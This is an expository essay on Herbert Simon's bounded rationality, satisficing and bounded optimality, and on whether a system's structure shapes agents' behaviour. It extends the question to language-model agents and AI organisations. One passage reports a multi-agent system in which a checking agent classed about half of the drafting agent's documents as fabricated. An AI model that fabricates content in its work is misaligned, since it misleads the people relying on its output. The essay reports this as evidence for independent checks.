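# Bounded rationality and how the structure of a system shapes the behaviour of its agents

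## Herbert Simon and the claim that structure shapes behaviour

Bounded rationality is choice by an agent with limited knowledge, attention, time and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the American social scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) introduced the term as shorthand for a proposal to replace the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory with one who has the information and computing capacity of real organisms. The same work includes a related structural claim, that an agent's behaviour depends on the environment and organisation it operates in. People who cannot calculate the best course rely on what their surroundings supply, so the options they happen to meet, the information that reaches them and the people they answer to all affect their decisions.

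Simon developed both ideas by studying people, firms and city governments. Computer scientists have returned to his work because AI programs now carry out long tasks with limited information and a limited budget. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), for instance, uses bounded rationality as a theoretical foundation for such programs. It is harder to say whether the structural claim also applies to these programs, partly because people use it to mean different things.

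### Economic man

Simon wanted to replace the figure known as "economic man". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described this figure as having wide and clear knowledge of his surroundings, stable and well-ordered preferences, and enough skill in computation to find the course of action that ranks highest among those preferences. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon explained that economic man must know every alternative open to him and know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. He must also be certain how he values those consequences now and how he will value them later, and be able to compare them on a single scale, however different they are.

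The figure grew more demanding over time. John Stuart Mill's version of 1844 was a self-interested person out to maximise his own utility. Frank Knight added perfect foresight and clearly defined risks in 1921. In the 1940s Paul Samuelson, and separately John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, turned economists' attention from how such a person reasons to what he chooses. In this modern form he ranks gambles by their expected utility. If a gamble *P* yields the consequence *x*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ, and *u* measures how much he values each consequence, then the gamble is worth

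*V*(*P*) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ).

Suppose every euro counts the same to him. An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is then worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. With a two-thirds chance of losing, the same stakes are worth nothing, so he prefers the even chance. He can calculate this easily because he already knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Simon objected that in most real decisions, people have to search for alternatives and know the consequences only imperfectly.

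Milton Friedman defended economists' theory in 1953 by arguing that a theory is realistic enough if it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand. Simon answered that the theory also predicts how individual people and firms decide, and that researchers can observe how they do so. He added that nobody had directly observed a firm balancing its costs and revenues at the margin as the theory predicts.

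Economic man is an extreme case of structure shaping behaviour. Simon said in the lecture that, given perfect rationality, the environment "fully determines" what he does. An observer learns from his conduct what his circumstances demanded but, as Simon (1996) put it in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, nothing about his own mind. Limits on rationality make the chooser's inner workings matter, since two people with different limits may act differently in the same situation. They also give the situation more ways to affect the choice. A tired official with forty files to clear may be swayed by which option came up first or which colleague delivered the news, neither of which would affect a perfectly rational agent.

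### One question in several disciplines

Simon came upon the problem as an undergraduate in 1934–35, when he studied how his home town, Milwaukee, ran its public playgrounds. The school board and the public works department managed them jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the recreation programme was for, and neither seemed to be trying to expand his own power. Yet they continually disagreed over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children's play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have moved money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. They could not, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. So each man relied on his own idea of a playground. The public works administrator saw it as a patch of green in a crowded grey city, while the recreation administrator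 saw it as a place where children could play together with adult help.

The case has a clear weakness as evidence that structure shapes behaviour, because different men held the two offices. Simon himself attributed such differences to knowledge, experience and organisational environment together. The two men would have had to swap positions to separate the effect of the office from that of the man.

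Simon writes in the autobiographical sketch *Herbert Simon* that he drifted into his later career as much as he chose it. The term paper led to a research job in municipal administration, which led to a post directing a research group at Berkeley from 1939 to 1942. There he wrote a dissertation on administrative decisions in his spare time, which grew into the book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Back in Chicago he joined the seminars of the Cowles Commission, a centre of mathematical economics, and learned to state his objections in the economists' own terms. In the early 1950s he and Albert Ando also worked out theorems on near decomposability, the property of a system whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them.

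By then he had moved to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh to help start a business school. While studying how firms decide, he and his colleagues repeatedly found that they lacked a good theory of how people solve problems. About 1954 he and Allen Newell, whom he had met at the RAND Corporation, concluded that they should develop one by writing computer programs that simulated the process. They presented their Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, usually considered the start of AI as a field. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, note that some regard the Logic Theorist as the first AI program, and they trace many of Simon's varied ideas back to decisions in organisations. He and Newell shared the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 1978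 he won the Nobel Prize in economics for what the prize's *Press release* (1978) described as research into decision-making within economic organisations.

As a student, Edward Feigenbaum asked Simon how he had mastered so many fields. "I am a monomaniac," Simon replied. "What I am a monomaniac about is decision-making." Feigenbaum told the story in an obituary that Man Without Qualities reposted as *Herbert Simon* (2013). Decision-making spans several fields because people are not omniscient. If they were, an economist could predict their choices from their circumstances and would need no psychology. Because their knowledge and understanding are limited, their choices also depend on how they search for options and when they stop. Simon called stopping at an option that is good enough "satisficing". Programs that search for solutions offer a way to study this process. Choices also depend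 on how an organisation divides up a problem that no member can solve alone. Simon called large organisations machinery for coping with the limits of human understanding.

### The same clerk in two offices

Imagine a clerk who decides customers' refund requests. In her first office, a screen counts the cases each clerk has closed that day, small refunds need no second signature, and she sees only the form the customer filled in. She then moves to an office where she sees the customer's whole history, a colleague rechecks every tenth decision, and complaints go back to whoever made the decision. Her training, temperament and sense of fairness have not changed, but she probably takes longer over each case and refuses different people.

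The clerk is the *agent*, something that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Her *environment* is everything outside her decision process that affects whether she reaches those goals, such as the customers, the refund law and the software. An *organisation* is a set of agents who have different roles and work towards a common goal, with lines of communication and authority between them. *Structure* is how the environment and organisation are arranged, including what the clerk can see, what she may do, what earns praise and who checks whom. As a rough test, structure is whatever would remain if another clerk replaced her.

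The test makes the boundary between agent and environment look clearer than it is. Simon pointed out in the 1955 paper that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism. If the clerk reads slowly, she has to plan around her reading speed just as she plans around a slow printer. This is why the definition of environment refers to the decision process rather than the body, and why two careful people can disagree about how much of an outcome to attribute to the agent.

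The same vocabulary fits AI, with a few more terms. A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to do tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. During training, developers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it, called weights, which strongly influence how it responds. A *language-model agent* is a language model that pursues a task over many steps using tools, memory and messages. For example, it might open a file, run a program, read the error and try again. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents act with little or no human oversight. Engineers use the term *scaffolding* for the extra software that equips a model to work as an agent. Scaffolding raises the slow-reader problem again, since a notebook the model can search is part of the agent for some purposes and part of its environment for others.

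A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents that affect one another through messages, shared resources or markets. The agents may cooperate, compete or merely interfere with each other. When they hold different roles and work towards a common goal, they form an *AI organisation*.

*Alignment* is the agreement of an AI system's behaviour with what its developers or users intend. Those two groups may want different things, so any use of the term needs to specify whose intentions it means. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity of a model or system, which makes it sound like a character trait. The claim that structure shapes behaviour gives some reason to question that description, because a model that behaves as intended when it works alone may behave differently in another organisational setting.

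AI also lets researchers carry out the office swap as an actual experiment. They can run identical copies of a model under two sets of rules and compare the results. A manager can't do this with a clerk, who can't work in two offices on the same morning with no memory of the other.

### Three versions of the structural claim

Behaviour (*b*) depends on both the agent's own traits (*a*) and the structure around the agent (*s*), or *b* = *f*(*a*, *s*). People who say that structure shapes behaviour may be making any of three claims about this relation.

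The *weak version* is that structure affects behaviour. If *a* stays fixed and *s* changes, *b* changes. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested this with artificial markets in which four buyers and four sellers, all language models, could trade a good. The good was worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible gain per round was 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, from matching the three buyers with the highest values to the three sellers with the lowest costs. Chupilkin kept the values, the costs and the instructions about pay-offs fixed and changed only the rules of exchange. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed price and a central procedure matches them, the agents realised 88.6% of the possible gain. Under bilateral bargaining, where buyers and sellers are paired at random and each side names one price, they realised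 56.4%. The results under three other sets of rules fell in between. The markets were tiny and lasted five rounds, but the difference is large, and the weak version requires only that there is one.

The *strong version* says that structure explains more of the differences in behaviour than the agents' own traits do. Chupilkin ran every market with four models released in 2025, so his results allow a rough comparison of how much behaviour varies across structures and across agents. Efficiency ranged from 56% to 89% across the sets of rules, averaged over the models, and from about 57% for Claude Sonnet to 81% for GPT-5, averaged over the rules. Chupilkin calls the two effects comparable. The effect of the rules also depended on the model. Gemini captured all of the possible gain in the call market but 35% in a continuous double auction, where traders arrive one at a time and accept or post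 offers, while Claude Sonnet did better in the auction. A standard split of the variation among the twenty averages (four models under five sets of rules) attributes about a third to the rules, a little over a fifth to the models, and nearly half to particular pairings of model and rules. The weak version can therefore be true even though the strong version remains in doubt.

Another difficulty with the strong version is that its truth depends on which agents and structures are compared. If ten clerks with identical training work in ten very different offices, the offices will seem to explain all the differences in their behaviour. But structure will seem to explain none of the difference between a scrupulously honest clerk and an embezzler who work in two branches of the same bank. The claim therefore makes little sense without a stated range of agents and settings.

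The claim can be true within such a range. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand curves tend to slope downwards under a wide variety of decision rules, including foolish ones, because a higher price shrinks what people can afford. The situation mostly explains that one pattern, whoever is choosing. Simon used the result against economists who took downward-sloping demand as evidence that consumers maximise. In Feigenbaum's summary, Simon's general position was that a decision-maker's surroundings influence choice as much as the decision-maker's own capacities do, though Simon's best-known image, an ant whose path across a beach is intricate only because the sand is, puts more emphasis on the surroundings.

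The *design version* says that changing the structure is a better way to get good behaviour than changing the agent. This is a claim about remedies, so it depends on what people can change, at what cost and with what side effects. The strong version can be true even if the design version is false. Suppose that refund decisions differ between two branches mainly because many of one branch's customers are fraudsters. Structure then explains most of the difference, but no manager can replace the customers, and a two-day course for the clerks may be the best remedy available.

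The design version can also be true where the strong version is false. If one clerk in twenty steals, and clerks otherwise behave alike in every branch, the differences in behaviour come almost entirely from the person. Requiring two people to sign each refund may still cost less and work more reliably than any attempt to reform the thief.

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) makes a similar argument about AI. Human institutions assume that individuals are unreliable and get dependable results by separating duties and checking work independently. Waites concludes that organisational structure, "not individual training", is the right way to make groups of AI agents reliable. The evidence comes from a system in which one agent drafts a document, another checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classed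 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated, and measured quality rose by an average of 79% between first submission and acceptance.

Those figures suggest that the checks were useful, but they do not show how structure compares with training. Waites observed a single working system built on one family of models, and did not compare it with a version that lacked the checks or one that put the same effort into better training. The analogy with human institutions is also imperfect. Employers rely on second signatures partly because they cannot retrain an adult's character, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model. How well retraining works, and how its cost compares with that of a second signature, are empirical questions that cannot be settled by counting the errors a checker catches.

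## How an agent with limited means chooses

In the 1955 paper, Simon listed the usual parts of a model of rational choice, then looked for a version that a real organism could use. One of his examples was a person selling a house. Suppose her alternatives, the set *A*, are to accept a neighbour's standing offer, advertise, or hold an auction. She may not think of all of them, so Simon used Å for the smaller set she considers. *S* is the set of possible outcomes, and *S*ₐ is the subset that could follow from alternative *a*. A pay-off function *V*(*s*) gives the value she places on outcome *s*. She may also know *P*ₐ(*s*), the probability of *s* if she chooses *a*.

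To keep things simple, let her pay-off be the price in dollars, and let each alternative have at most two possible prices.

| Alternative | Lower possible price | Higher possible price |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the neighbour's offer | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Advertise | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Hold an auction | $8,000 | $26,000 |

Simon set out three classical rules for choosing. Under the *max-min rule*, the seller picks the alternative whose worst outcome is best, so she takes the neighbour's $14,000. Under the *expected-value rule*, she picks the alternative with the highest average outcome, weighted by probability, as economic man does. If the two prices in each row are equally likely, the rows are worth $14,000, $15,000 and $17,000, and she holds the auction. The *certainty rule* applies when she knows the outcome of each alternative and can pick the best. If she has learned that only bargain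 hunters will come to the auction and that a keen family will answer the advertisement, she advertises.

So the three rules can lead the same seller to three different choices, depending on what she knows. Her choice also depends on which options she considers. If an auction never occurs to her, the expected-value rule leads her to advertise.

The max-min rule requires no probabilities, but an agent using it must have thought of every outcome, since the one she overlooked may be the worst. The expected-value rule requires a probability for each outcome as well, and the certainty rule requires perfect foresight. All three rules also require economic man's ability to rank any two outcomes. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in complex situations, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind. He acknowledged that his own proposals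 rested on what he called "casual empiricism" rather than experiments.

### Making the problem smaller

Simon first simplified the pay-off to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. In his example, a house seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon called this threshold her *aspiration level*, a term he took from psychology. An economist would set the threshold at the price where she is indifferent between selling and keeping the house.

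She can now look for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, and then for an alternative whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. With a threshold of $14,000, only the neighbour's offer passes. At $12,000 advertising passes as well, and she takes whichever of the two she examines first. At $15,000 nothing passes. Any alternative she finds this way guarantees a satisfactory result, but there may be several or none. This is satisficing, a name Simon introduced in a sequel published the following year.

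One objection is that a seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that she may never have to choose between them, because offers often come one at a time and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. He added that a two-valued pay-off can roughly approximate a finer one if extra money matters much less to her beyond a certain point.

The second simplification is that the chooser needs less information. She may start with only a vague idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, but once she knows which outcomes would satisfy her, she can investigate just the actions that might lead to them.

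Simon thought chess players search selectively. At move 20, White has in mind some clearly won positions around move 30. White picks a move that might lead to one of them and examines Black's replies. If Black has an escape, White drops the move and tries another. If a reply leads to an unexpected position that is also winning, White adds it to the list. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, can unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways, or about thirty legal moves per turn. He tried the selective method on two middle-game positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

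Two positions are a small sample, and the reduction in analysis depends on the player's ability to recognise a won position without analysing it to the end. A player who misjudges a position may launch a losing attack. In a 1953 draft of the paper, Simon described the defender's job as finding the lines that the attacker has analysed inaccurately.

Later research supported this picture. Studies begun by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) tested a satisficing model in which players misjudge complex alternatives more often than simple ones. In data on hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced players, the effects of complexity matched this model, and Salant and Spenkuch rejected maximisation.

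A third simplification is to drop the requirement that every pay-off fit on one scale. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, without knowing how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon let the pay-off be a list of numbers, *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, with a separate minimum *k*ᵢ for each. An outcome is satisfactory if *V*ᵢ ≥ *k*ᵢ for every *i*. The same method works for a group whose members want different things, with one minimum per member. The only rule it provides for choosing between two jobs that both pass is to take the first one found.

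There is some evidence that people choose this way even when little is at stake. *Satisficing*, a survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), describes an experiment in which Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked people's eyes as they chose between brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate threshold for each attribute predicted the choices much more closely than one based on expected utility.

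A chooser's aspiration level rises if she easily finds satisfactory alternatives, which leaves fewer that pass. If she keeps failing to find one, the level falls until one passes. She may also respond to failure by considering more alternatives, and Simon thought that more persistent organisms would rely more on this than on lowering their aspirations. He had given students and friends a problem with a gamble between large profit and ruin, where nobody could compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones.

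Used-car dealers adjust their aspirations in a regular way. In research by Artinger and Gigerenzer, nearly all dealers started with a high price, held it for a fixed period, then cut it, usually by a set margin, and repeated this until the car sold. They held prices for less time where there were more competitors. Because of this routine, two almost identical cars on the same lot can have different prices if one has been there longer. An equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices in the market but did not predict how dealers changed the price of a particular car.

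### The right choice and a sensible way of choosing

Some twenty years later, Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* distinguished two standards that people often confuse. Behaviour is *substantively rational* when it is the right way to achieve given goals under given conditions, and *procedurally rational* when it results from appropriate deliberation. If the seller accepts $17,000 after a careful search, and a stranger would have offered $25,000 the next morning, her choice was procedurally rational even though she missed the best outcome. If she had held out because of a horoscope, she would have got the better price by a worse procedure.

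A standard algorithm can solve some problems exactly. For example, it can find the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional limits, given the price and composition of every food. Other problems are too large to solve by checking every possibility. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 50 cities has more than 10⁶² possible routes. He can go to the nearest unvisited city each time, which often gives a good route, though not necessarily the shortest. Simon argued that for problems like this, a useful theory of rationality has to be about efficient ways to find good solutions.

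But a procedure that usually works can also fail on an easy problem. Simon described experiments in which people predicted a random sequence of 70% Xs and 30% Os. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody did this. People looked for a pattern and guessed X about 70% of the time, which made them right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Looking for patterns is a reasonable habit where patterns are common, but here it lowered their accuracy by twelve percentage points. The example also exposes a weakness in the procedural standard, which calls for "appropriate deliberation" but doesn't specify how much or what kind, whereas the diet problem has a correct answer.

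### Is satisficing only optimisation with search costs?

Many economists think they can fill that gap without giving up optimisation. In 1961 George Stigler analysed buying a second-hand car as a search that continues until the expected gain from looking further no longer exceeds the cost. On this view, someone who stops at a good-enough car is still maximising, once we count the time and trouble of searching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists still commonly model bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints.

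Simon had already shown how a threshold could be optimal in the appendix to his 1955 paper, where a seller sets an acceptance price each day. He proved that her best price for today equals what she can expect to get if she waits and sets her later prices optimally. If there is a last day on which she will certainly sell, she can work out each day's price backwards from that day.

Suppose she receives one offer a day, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and she must sell by the fourth day. On day four she must take whatever she is offered, which averages $15,000. On day three she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of offers are above that, and they average $17,500, so if she reaches day three she can expect ½ × 17,500 + ½ × 15,000 = $16,250. This is the lowest price she should accept on day two. The same calculation gives $16,953 for day one. If she follows this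 plan, she earns $17,417 on average.

Waiting costs nothing in this example except the approach of the deadline. The economist Radner, in *Satisficing*, gives the conditions for a fixed threshold. Each offer is an independent draw from the same known distribution, each costs the same to obtain, and the searcher wants to maximise the best offer found minus the total cost. She should then stop at the first offer that reaches some level *a*. At that level, the expected improvement from one more offer just equals its cost *c*:

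E[max(*X* − *a*, 0)] = *c*,

where *X* is the next offer. With the same range of prices and no deadline, a cost of $200 per offer gives a threshold of $18,000. Simon's $15,000 would be optimal if each offer cost her $1,250.

A searcher who does not know the distribution can sometimes still use an optimal threshold. In the "secretary problem", an employer sees candidates in random order, can rank only those seen so far, and cannot return to anyone already passed over. The employer has the best chance of hiring the top candidate by passing over about the first 37% and then taking the first who beats all of them. Artinger and colleagues point out that the best of that early group serves as an aspiration level.

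These results support the economists' objection up to a point. A person who stops at a threshold may be following an optimal rule, and we can't tell from the stopping alone. But Radner notes that even in fairly simple search problems, an optimal rule need not be a threshold. Suppose the seller believes that the buyers in town are either all families, who offer exactly $15,000, or all developers, who offer $16,000 or $25,000 with equal probability. Another offer costs her $500, and earlier offers stay open. If she is offered $15,000, she should accept, because the buyers must be families and nothing better is coming. She should refuse $16,000, because the buyers must then be developers and an offer of $25,000 is likely to turn up soon. No threshold set before the offer arrives would have her accept $15,000 and refuse $16,000.

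The objection also depends on the searcher having the facts needed to optimise. Simon pointed out that the seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers to set the best price, though she needs none of it to apply that price once it is set. He suggested that without this information she will start with a high price and adjust it in light of the offers she receives.

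If the seller in the four-day example uses round minimums of $17,000, then $16,000, then $15,000, and accepts any offer on day four, she earns $17,415 on average, about $2 less than the optimum. Those minimums work well only because they suit the range of offers. If offers run from $5,000 to $15,000 instead, she refuses everything until day four and gets $10,000 on average, whereas the best plan for that range earns $12,417. A seller who had computed exact minimums from the wrong range would do just as badly. When the probabilities are uncertain, noticing that offers are low may be more valuable than calculating precisely.

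In his Nobel lecture, Simon accepted that satisficing with adjustable aspirations might in the long run be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs. He cared more that people could do it with incomplete information and a reasonable amount of calculation. The two accounts also predict different steps along the way. Caplin, Dean and Martin tested this in 2011 by having people report their preferred option at every moment of a search. Participants examined options one by one, switched when they found a better one, and stopped when an option exceeded their aspiration level. This is good evidence for the satisficing process, but it does not rule out that people arrived at a near-optimal aspiration level. According to Artinger and colleagues, people who can learn from experience come close to an optimal stopping rule.

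### The cost of deciding how to decide

Working backwards over four days takes a few minutes. For a harder problem, calculating how long to search may itself take considerable time and resources, and a consistent optimiser should count those too. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage noted that, under standard theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π should compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for this cost without paradox. He suspected that it could not, but was unable to prove it.

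Each attempt to account for the effort of deciding creates another problem. To decide optimally which offer to accept, the seller must work out how long to search. Before that, she should work out how much effort that calculation deserves, which also takes effort. John Conlisk described the result in 1996 as an infinite regress. In practice she has to stop somewhere and use a method she has not shown to be optimal. Radner drew the same conclusion about search strategies, arguing that at some level it is no longer fruitful to assume that people search for improvements optimally.

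The regress is a strong argument against the idea that people reach optimal decisions by calculating everything they would have to give up, including the time and effort spent calculating. It is a weaker argument against the claim that they behave *as if* they had done so, because habit, teaching or natural selection might have given them a good method that they never had to derive. But an economist who makes this claim needs evidence that such a process has produced the optimal method, and cannot infer it just from people's limited time.

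Simon conceded that one can formally describe a satisficing procedure as optimisation by adding a cost and a return for computation. But he thought this description missed the important change, from defining the best solution to devising a workable procedure. His more basic objection, in the 1955 paper, was that the organism generally doesn't know the costs of search and has no weights for combining different kinds of pay-off. If the seller cannot say how many dollars a kind buyer is worth to her, she has no single total to maximise, however much time she has.

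### Choosing a method instead of an action

In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a different answer, *bounded optimality*, which optimises the program an agent runs rather than its individual decisions. For a machine *M* and an environment *E*, let *L* be the set of all programs that can run on *M*, and let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the agent's average performance when *M* runs program *l* in *E*. The bounded-optimal program is the one in *L* with the highest *V*. Slow thinking lowers *V* automatically, because the environment keeps changing while the machine computes.

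If the exact calculation takes the seller with four days a whole day, the first offer lapses and she has three days of optimal selling left, worth $16,953. Accepting the first offer earns $15,000. The crude plan, which sets minimum prices of $17,000, $16,000 and $15,000 and then accepts any offer on the last day, needs no calculation and earns $17,415, the most of the three methods. If the exact calculation didn't use up a selling day, it would earn her $2 more than the crude plan.

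The regress stops because she doesn't have to prove that her method is the best. An estate agent who knows the town could write the three prices on a card for her. A method can be bounded-optimal for a given machine and environment even if she hasn't compared it with the alternatives, just as a route can be the shortest even if the traveller hasn't checked the others. But somebody still has to find the method, and searching through all possible programs may be far harder than selling a house. That effort makes sense for a designer whose program will run millions of times. The definition describes a good method but doesn't help a person facing a new problem alone to find one.

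*Resource-rational analysis* applies a similar idea to human psychology. Researchers such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths specify the problem a person faces, the mental strategies available and what each costs. They then derive the strategy *h* that maximises

E[*u*(*h*)] − E[*c*(*h*)],

the expected benefit of its results minus the expected cost of the time and effort, and compare it with what people do. Suppose someone estimates the boiling point of water on Everest by starting from 100°C and adjusting downwards. Each adjustment takes effort, and later ones improve the estimate by less and less. If precision matters little, the person should stop early, with an answer that is still too high. An experimenter who ignored effort would record a bias, when the person may have made good use of a limited mind.

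Some experiments fit this account. Payne, Bettman and Johnson found in 1988 that people under time pressure switch to simpler strategies, and Artinger and colleagues cite later work concluding that people tend to trade mental effort against its benefits rationally. However, the approach becomes too flexible if researchers can choose how much effort to assume after seeing the behaviour, because almost any mistake is optimal if avoiding it would have taken enough effort. The test is much stronger when they measure effort in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum stressed another problem in their 2015 review of such models, which is that calculating the best trade-off is often intractable.

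Both approaches keep Simon's central point, that one cannot judge a choice without considering the chooser's computing power and the procedures it allows. They also leave room for satisficing, which may be the best available method. But they reject "good enough" as the final standard, so the analyst needs three things that Simon was unwilling to assume: a single scale for comparing pay-offs with effort, a list of possible methods, and a description of the environment accurate enough to score those methods. Simon did say in 1955 that comparing two decision procedures usually requires a broader standard of rationality that covers both. Bounded optimality provides one where the analyst can specify the problem this fully. There may be no best program for someone who is comparing jobs whose merits she cannot combine into one score, or who faces outcomes that nobody has thought of, but she can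 still look for a job that meets her minimum on each count.

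## How the environment shapes what an agent does

The house seller's round prices earned her almost as much as the exact ones, but only because they suited the offers buyers made in her town. Simon examined this kind of dependence more closely in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), a companion to his paper on choice. He asked how simple a chooser could be and still behave in ways that suited its surroundings.

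### A creature that looks for food

Simon imagined a creature whose only need is food. It lives on a bare surface with a few scattered heaps of food, and it can see only a small circle around itself. As Miłkowski (2017) explains in *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems*, it wanders at random until it sees a heap, then goes there and eats. It can also rest if a meal contains more energy than the creature uses, on average, to find and eat one.

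Simon then turned the surface into a maze of branching paths. His autobiography, *Models of My Life*, includes a short story he wrote to explain the maze without equations. A man named Hugo lives alone in a windowless castle. Each room has four or five glass doors that lock behind him, so he can never go back. A few rooms contain a table laid with food. Hugo can see through five or six doors in a row, and when he is hungry he looks through each exit in turn. If he sees no table, he picks a door, walks through the next room and looks again. He usually spots a meal within an hour or two, and his longest search took four hours.

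The chance of starving depends on four numbers. Let *p* be the share of points in the maze that hold food, *d* the number of paths leading on from each point, *v* the number of steps ahead the creature can see, and *H* the number of steps it can take between meals before it starves. Each step brings *d*ᵛ new points into view at the edge of its sight. The creature needs *v* steps to reach any food it sees there, so it must see some within its first *H* − *v* steps. In that time it sees

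*N* = (*H* − *v*) × *d*ᵛ

new points. Each is empty with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are empty, and that the creature starves before its next meal, is

*Q* = (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose that one point in 10,000 holds food, that ten paths lead on from each point, and that the creature can take 100 steps between meals. If it sees two steps ahead, it scans 98 × 100 = 9,800 new points and has about a 37.5% chance of starving before its next meal. If it sees three steps ahead, it scans 97,000 points and the chance falls to about 6 in 100,000. If it still sees only two steps ahead but can take 200 steps between meals, the chance falls only to 14%. With 100 steps between meals, a creature that sees two steps ahead has less than a 1% chance of surviving until its tenth meal, while one that sees three steps ahead has a 94% chance of reaching its thousandth.

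Both creatures choose their paths at random until they see food. Their results differ because the maze branches so much that one extra step of sight reveals many more points. On an open square grid, a creature that can see three steps ahead and walks in a straight line sees only seven new points per step. With food as rare as before, it starves about 93% of the time. It does worse if it keeps turning and looks over the same ground again. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose simulation of the 1956 model, likewise shows that fairly direct movement makes search more efficient, and that sight matters where food is rare.

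Simon stressed that the creature needs no utility function. It only has to tell food from everything else and notice when it is hungry. It seldom sees two heaps of food at once, and when it does, either is good enough, so it need not compare them. If it also needs water, it can look for whichever it is short of, without calculating a trade-off between the two. This works because the two searches hardly compete for time. Hugo's diary shows about three hours a day looking for food, two eating and ten wandering idly, so he could look for water every afternoon without missing a meal. An economist could still assign a utility of 1 to being fed and 0 to being hungry, but this would not improve the prediction.

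The argument is weaker if food is scarcer or the creature is harder to please. Hugo, for example, walks away from a table one day because it has dark rye bread and he wants French bread, and he later acquires a taste for ripe olives. If the creature that sees three steps ahead accepts only one heap in ten, its risk of starving rises from 0.006% to about 38%. It then has to decide how much hunger a better meal is worth, a kind of comparison it could previously avoid. It can still manage without a full utility function if it lowers its aspiration level as it gets hungrier.

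### The ant on the beach

Simon gave the idea its best-known form in a 1968 lecture that became a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He described an ant walking home across a beach. It knows roughly where home is but cannot foresee the obstacles on the way, so it climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes round a pebble and sometimes takes a long detour. Drawn on paper, its path looks irregular and hard to describe. Simon suggested that a friend who saw only the drawing might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, or for a student's search for a proof in geometry. He hypothesised that the ant is quite simple as a behaving system, and that its path is complicated largely because the beach is complicated.

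Simon acknowledged that an ant's cells are complex, but thought that most of this complexity might have no bearing on its route. A robot with a few rules for slopes and obstacles might leave much the same track. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that explored a room and returned to a nest to recharge. Miłkowski (2016) notes in *Models of Environment* that Simon acknowledged the resemblance between these machines and his account of bounded rationality as early as 1956.

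Observing one path on one beach is not enough to determine whether the ant or the sand causes the bends. One would have to put the ant on a smooth floor and see whether its path straightened, or put another small creature on the same beach with the same home to reach. Simon expected the second creature to take a similar path. Real ants are also somewhat less simple than the image suggests, as Callebaut (2007) notes in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, citing later research showing that they respond to quite a large number of cues.

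Simon then replaced "ant" with "human being". People are quite simple too, he proposed, and their behaviour looks complicated largely because their environment is. His evidence came from puzzles such as this sum, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Ten digits can be matched to ten letters in 3,628,800 ways, but the sum rules out most of them. In the last column 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0. In the second column O + E produces O, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9. Since 0 is taken, E must be 9. Anyone who solves the puzzle efficiently will make deductions like these, whatever their temperament. Because correct steps mostly reflect the sum, we learn more about the solver from mistakes, such as forgetting a carried 1 or trying the same digit twice.

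Newell and Simon studied individual solvers closely and built computer models of them that had limited short-term memory and took one step of thought at a time. They concluded that the task and the solver's intelligence together largely determine behaviour, but they also found that solvers' methods differed substantially. Miłkowski points out that the puzzle cannot explain those differences, because everyone had the same one. So these studies support the strong version of the structural claim as an explanation of why people behave differently on a puzzle than in a chess game, but not of why two people behave differently on the same puzzle.

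### Is memory part of the environment?

Simon defended his claim about people only for thinking, although he believed it also held for the whole person, "glands and viscera" included. This restriction leaves out much of what people usually mean by character. Even if the claim is correct, it does not explain why one clerk embezzles and another in the same office does not.

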